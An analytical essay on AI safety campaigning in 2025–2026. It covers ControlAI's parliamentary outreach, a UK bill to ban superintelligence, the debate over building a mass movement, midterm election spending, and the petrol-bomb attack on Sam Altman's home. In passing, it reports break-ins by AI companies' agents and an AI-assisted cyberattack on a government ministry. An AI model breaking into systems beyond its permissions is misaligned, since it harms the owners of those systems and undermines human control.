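By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. They belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and disclosed that ControlAI staff helped found the group and commented on their draft.

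About three ControlAI staff did the parliamentary work. Roughly half of the lawmakers who met them and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. That is an impressive rate, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

Counting every kind of lawmaker, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year. Zero Hour, the climate campaign that lgonza considered most similar, gained about 45. The comparison changes if only MPs count:

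| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour therefore comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have less power over national law. ControlAI started with a much less familiar subject, so matching Zero Hour's pace was still an achievement, though not an exceptional one. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted a referendum on the EU before the People's Pledge existed.

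ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the industry does. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but the gap matters because ministers control most of what Parliament has time to pass.

ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Its work in Canada led to parliamentary hearings at which Max Tegmark, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and ControlAI's own staff testified. The method therefore works outside Britain, at least for getting meetings. ControlAI could test whether briefings change what lawmakers do by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first, then comparing what the two groups said and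 did about AI a year later.

### From signatures to a bill

Some stronger actions did follow. In March 2026, eleven MPs backed an amendment that would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would ban AI systems able to seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing the people in charge. Offenders could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. But backbench bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

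Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The letter answers part of the February objection, because signing it meant supporting a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the original statement's.

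Lake also planned to open a debate in the Commons chamber on 19 November, the first there on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). The critic had wondered whether any MP treated an AI takeover as one of their five main issues. Lake and Sobel now plausibly do, though two MPs are far short of a majority.

It is hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Alfour had expected support to snowball, but ControlAI's list grew by 13 names between February and May, and at the end of July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125". The letter and the bill came after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which alarmed many politicians who had never dealt with ControlAI. ControlAI probably helped most by having a draft bill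 and willing sponsors ready when the break-ins made other people pay attention.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, and also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in which AI appeared to have played a part. Alfour had criticised the institute for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends, but its technical work gave the prime minister his main evidence, which supports the critic's view that campaigners need evaluators.

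Burnham promised to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. They do not include a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already rejected measures short of a ban, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

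Supporters of the campaign don't all want the same thing either. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include official recognition that superintelligence is a security threat and large investments in Britain's own AI capabilities. PauseAI might not count that investment as a success.

### The quarrel over a mass movement

ControlAI works mainly through meetings with lawmakers. Other campaigners want the support of large numbers of voters, and think they can get it only by allying with people who are angry about AI for other reasons.

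Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will act on AI regardless and will listen to whichever groups turn up in force. In his view, extinction does not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few billionaires are gathering enormous power with no one to restrain them. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

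Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against building a public movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He wrote that AI safety had two political strengths, expert credibility and broad but unorganised public support, and that a movement could damage both. Katja Grace thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous.

Leicht worries first that a movement cannot change its demands fast enough. Researchers keep learning which rules would help, but supporters who have marched for one policy may see a change as betrayal. Supporters also cannot tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A road safety campaign, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. He expects the movement to drift towards causes with clearer results and a larger following, such as opposition to technology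 companies in general.

He also thinks organised support persuades politicians less than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht believes they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year organising that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as paid activism. He cites research which found that radical activists can make moderates more effective, as Elmore had argued, but only when people can clearly tell the two apart. He doubts people could do so in AI safety, where the same donors often fund both.

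Some of these predictions can now be compared with events. Leicht cited a limit of around 10²⁵ training operations as an example of a demand that was already outdated. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used that number, ten times MIRI's proposed limit, in a bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the training of systems above the limit until a federal regulator had set safety rules. But PauseAI dropped GPT-4 as its threshold between 2024 and 2025 without any obvious revolt among its members.

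Opponents have also attacked the campaign over its funding. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) treats ControlAI's funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as evidence of a hidden plan behind the British and American bills. The article is partisan and doesn't prove that such a plan exists, but it is the attack Leicht expected. It also shows that avoiding a mass movement offers little protection from such attacks, since ControlAI had mostly talked to lawmakers.

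Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047. McCoy's allies might reply that they want nearly the same thing, but with the groups working together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests that cooperation might not be easy. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a proposed data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have little in common except a dislike of what AI companies are doing.

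Readers of Transformer raised two further objections to McCoy's plan. One thought it would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause that could not influence a Republican government. That reader wanted campaigners to make a separate case to conservatives, who also have reason to fear mass unemployment and extinction. Another said that loss of control over AI is a different problem from job losses, and that "centering the most impacted" makes no sense when everyone is threatened. The danger does extend to everyone, but McCoy's argument is about who will join the campaign.

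### Protests and polls

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to ask AI companies to commit to pausing if the others did too. Holly Elmore and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke. Estimates of the crowd ranged from a few dozen to about 200. Transformer describes the protesters as mostly men and nearly all white. San Francisco has many people who follow AI closely and a long tradition of protest, so the turnout suggests that a conditional pause by company heads is not yet a popular cause. One protest is weak evidence of how many people would turn out for a different demand.

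Polls show far more unease about AI than the protest did. An NBC News poll found that American voters felt worse, on balance, about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, itself very unpopular. But a 2025 poll by Seismic, a research group, found that people of every age, sex and background it examined ranked extinction last among their worries about AI. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety.

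Both sides can use these results. If extinction ranks last among people's worries, campaigners who talk only about extinction will struggle to build a large movement, as McCoy says. But politicians who respond to a broader movement will start with the worries that rank highest, as Leicht fears. People who rank extinction last may also still take the warning seriously. The 64% who told FLI's pollsters in 2025 that nobody should yet build superintelligence may have meant it, while caring more about their jobs and their children.

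### Money and the elections of November 2026

The 2026 American midterm elections gave politicians a stronger reason to notice AI than any protest had. Two networks of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic and Dario Amodei.

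According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates (at least 85%) won, with two races still undecided. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the win rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters.

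The close races went worse for the industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the results for AI and cryptocurrency committees together. The side they supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning one. Leading the Future's network also backed the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of its spending on her range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million.

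Safety groups had expensive failures too. In a Democratic primary in New York that June, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, and other legislators may remember that the industry beat a prominent advocate of regulation with about half as much money. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

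A national swing towards the Democrats explains much of what happened. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that by the autumn both AI networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's committees were already changing tactics before the vote because of hostility from both parties. When groups withdraw from most of the close contests, the results cannot show whether their message works.

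Still, voters were thinking about AI. In one exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. In another, cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. That question asked about AI and data centres together, and data centres may account for much of the answer. Several Democrats who defeated Republicans had campaigned on data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to them had helped shape important races.

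*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Residents seem to have worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A town can reject a data centre for these reasons and still be happy for the company to build it elsewhere.

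These results support McCoy's claim that campaigning on ordinary grievances can defeat the industry's candidates, which campaigning on superintelligence had never done. They also partly confirm Leicht's fear, because most of the winners promised action on bills and billionaires. But extinction remained part of the debate. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a new federal department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Democrats are about to control both chambers, so the Sanders and Casar bill could at least get hearings, though Trump could veto it if it passed.

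Public First's role is awkward for people who want a halt, because the largest spender on the side of regulation depends partly on money from Anthropic, a frontier AI company whose chief executive calls a full pause undesirable. Public First's success helps candidates who want stricter rules, but it may also help Anthropic decide which rules count as reasonable. One reader of Transformer objected that voters dislike wealthy outsiders spending money on primaries, even when they agree with the outsiders.

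### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and, according to press reports, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. These were allegations and early reports, not court findings. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

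PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone could join its server, so the messages do not show that PauseAI encouraged the suspect or knew what he was allegedly planning.

Some people blame blunt warnings for encouraging violence. Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence would save lives, and careless language could make this more likely. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the companies down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

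A Transformer article offers a different explanation: the AI safety community raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. The article compares AI with climate change, where decades of frightening warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. It argues that campaigns give angry people something lawful to do, and that if campaigners stayed silent, those people would be left to more extreme voices.

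The climate comparison is only partly reassuring. Climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of companies could kill everyone within a few years, so their followers have less reason to think that stopping one person would save the world. If the reports about his messages are right, the suspect had also already found a group that organises lawful protests. But 34 messages in two years hardly amounts to taking part in a campaign.

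Many people who cheered the attack online seemed to be angry at rich executives, not afraid of extinction. That anger would exist even if MIRI and PauseAI said nothing. Those groups also couldn't withdraw the warning by going quiet, since Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction. We can't tell from a single attack whether warnings or a lack of political outlets did more to cause it. Campaigners can guard against both by stating the danger plainly, ruling out violence every time, and giving frightened people something useful to do.
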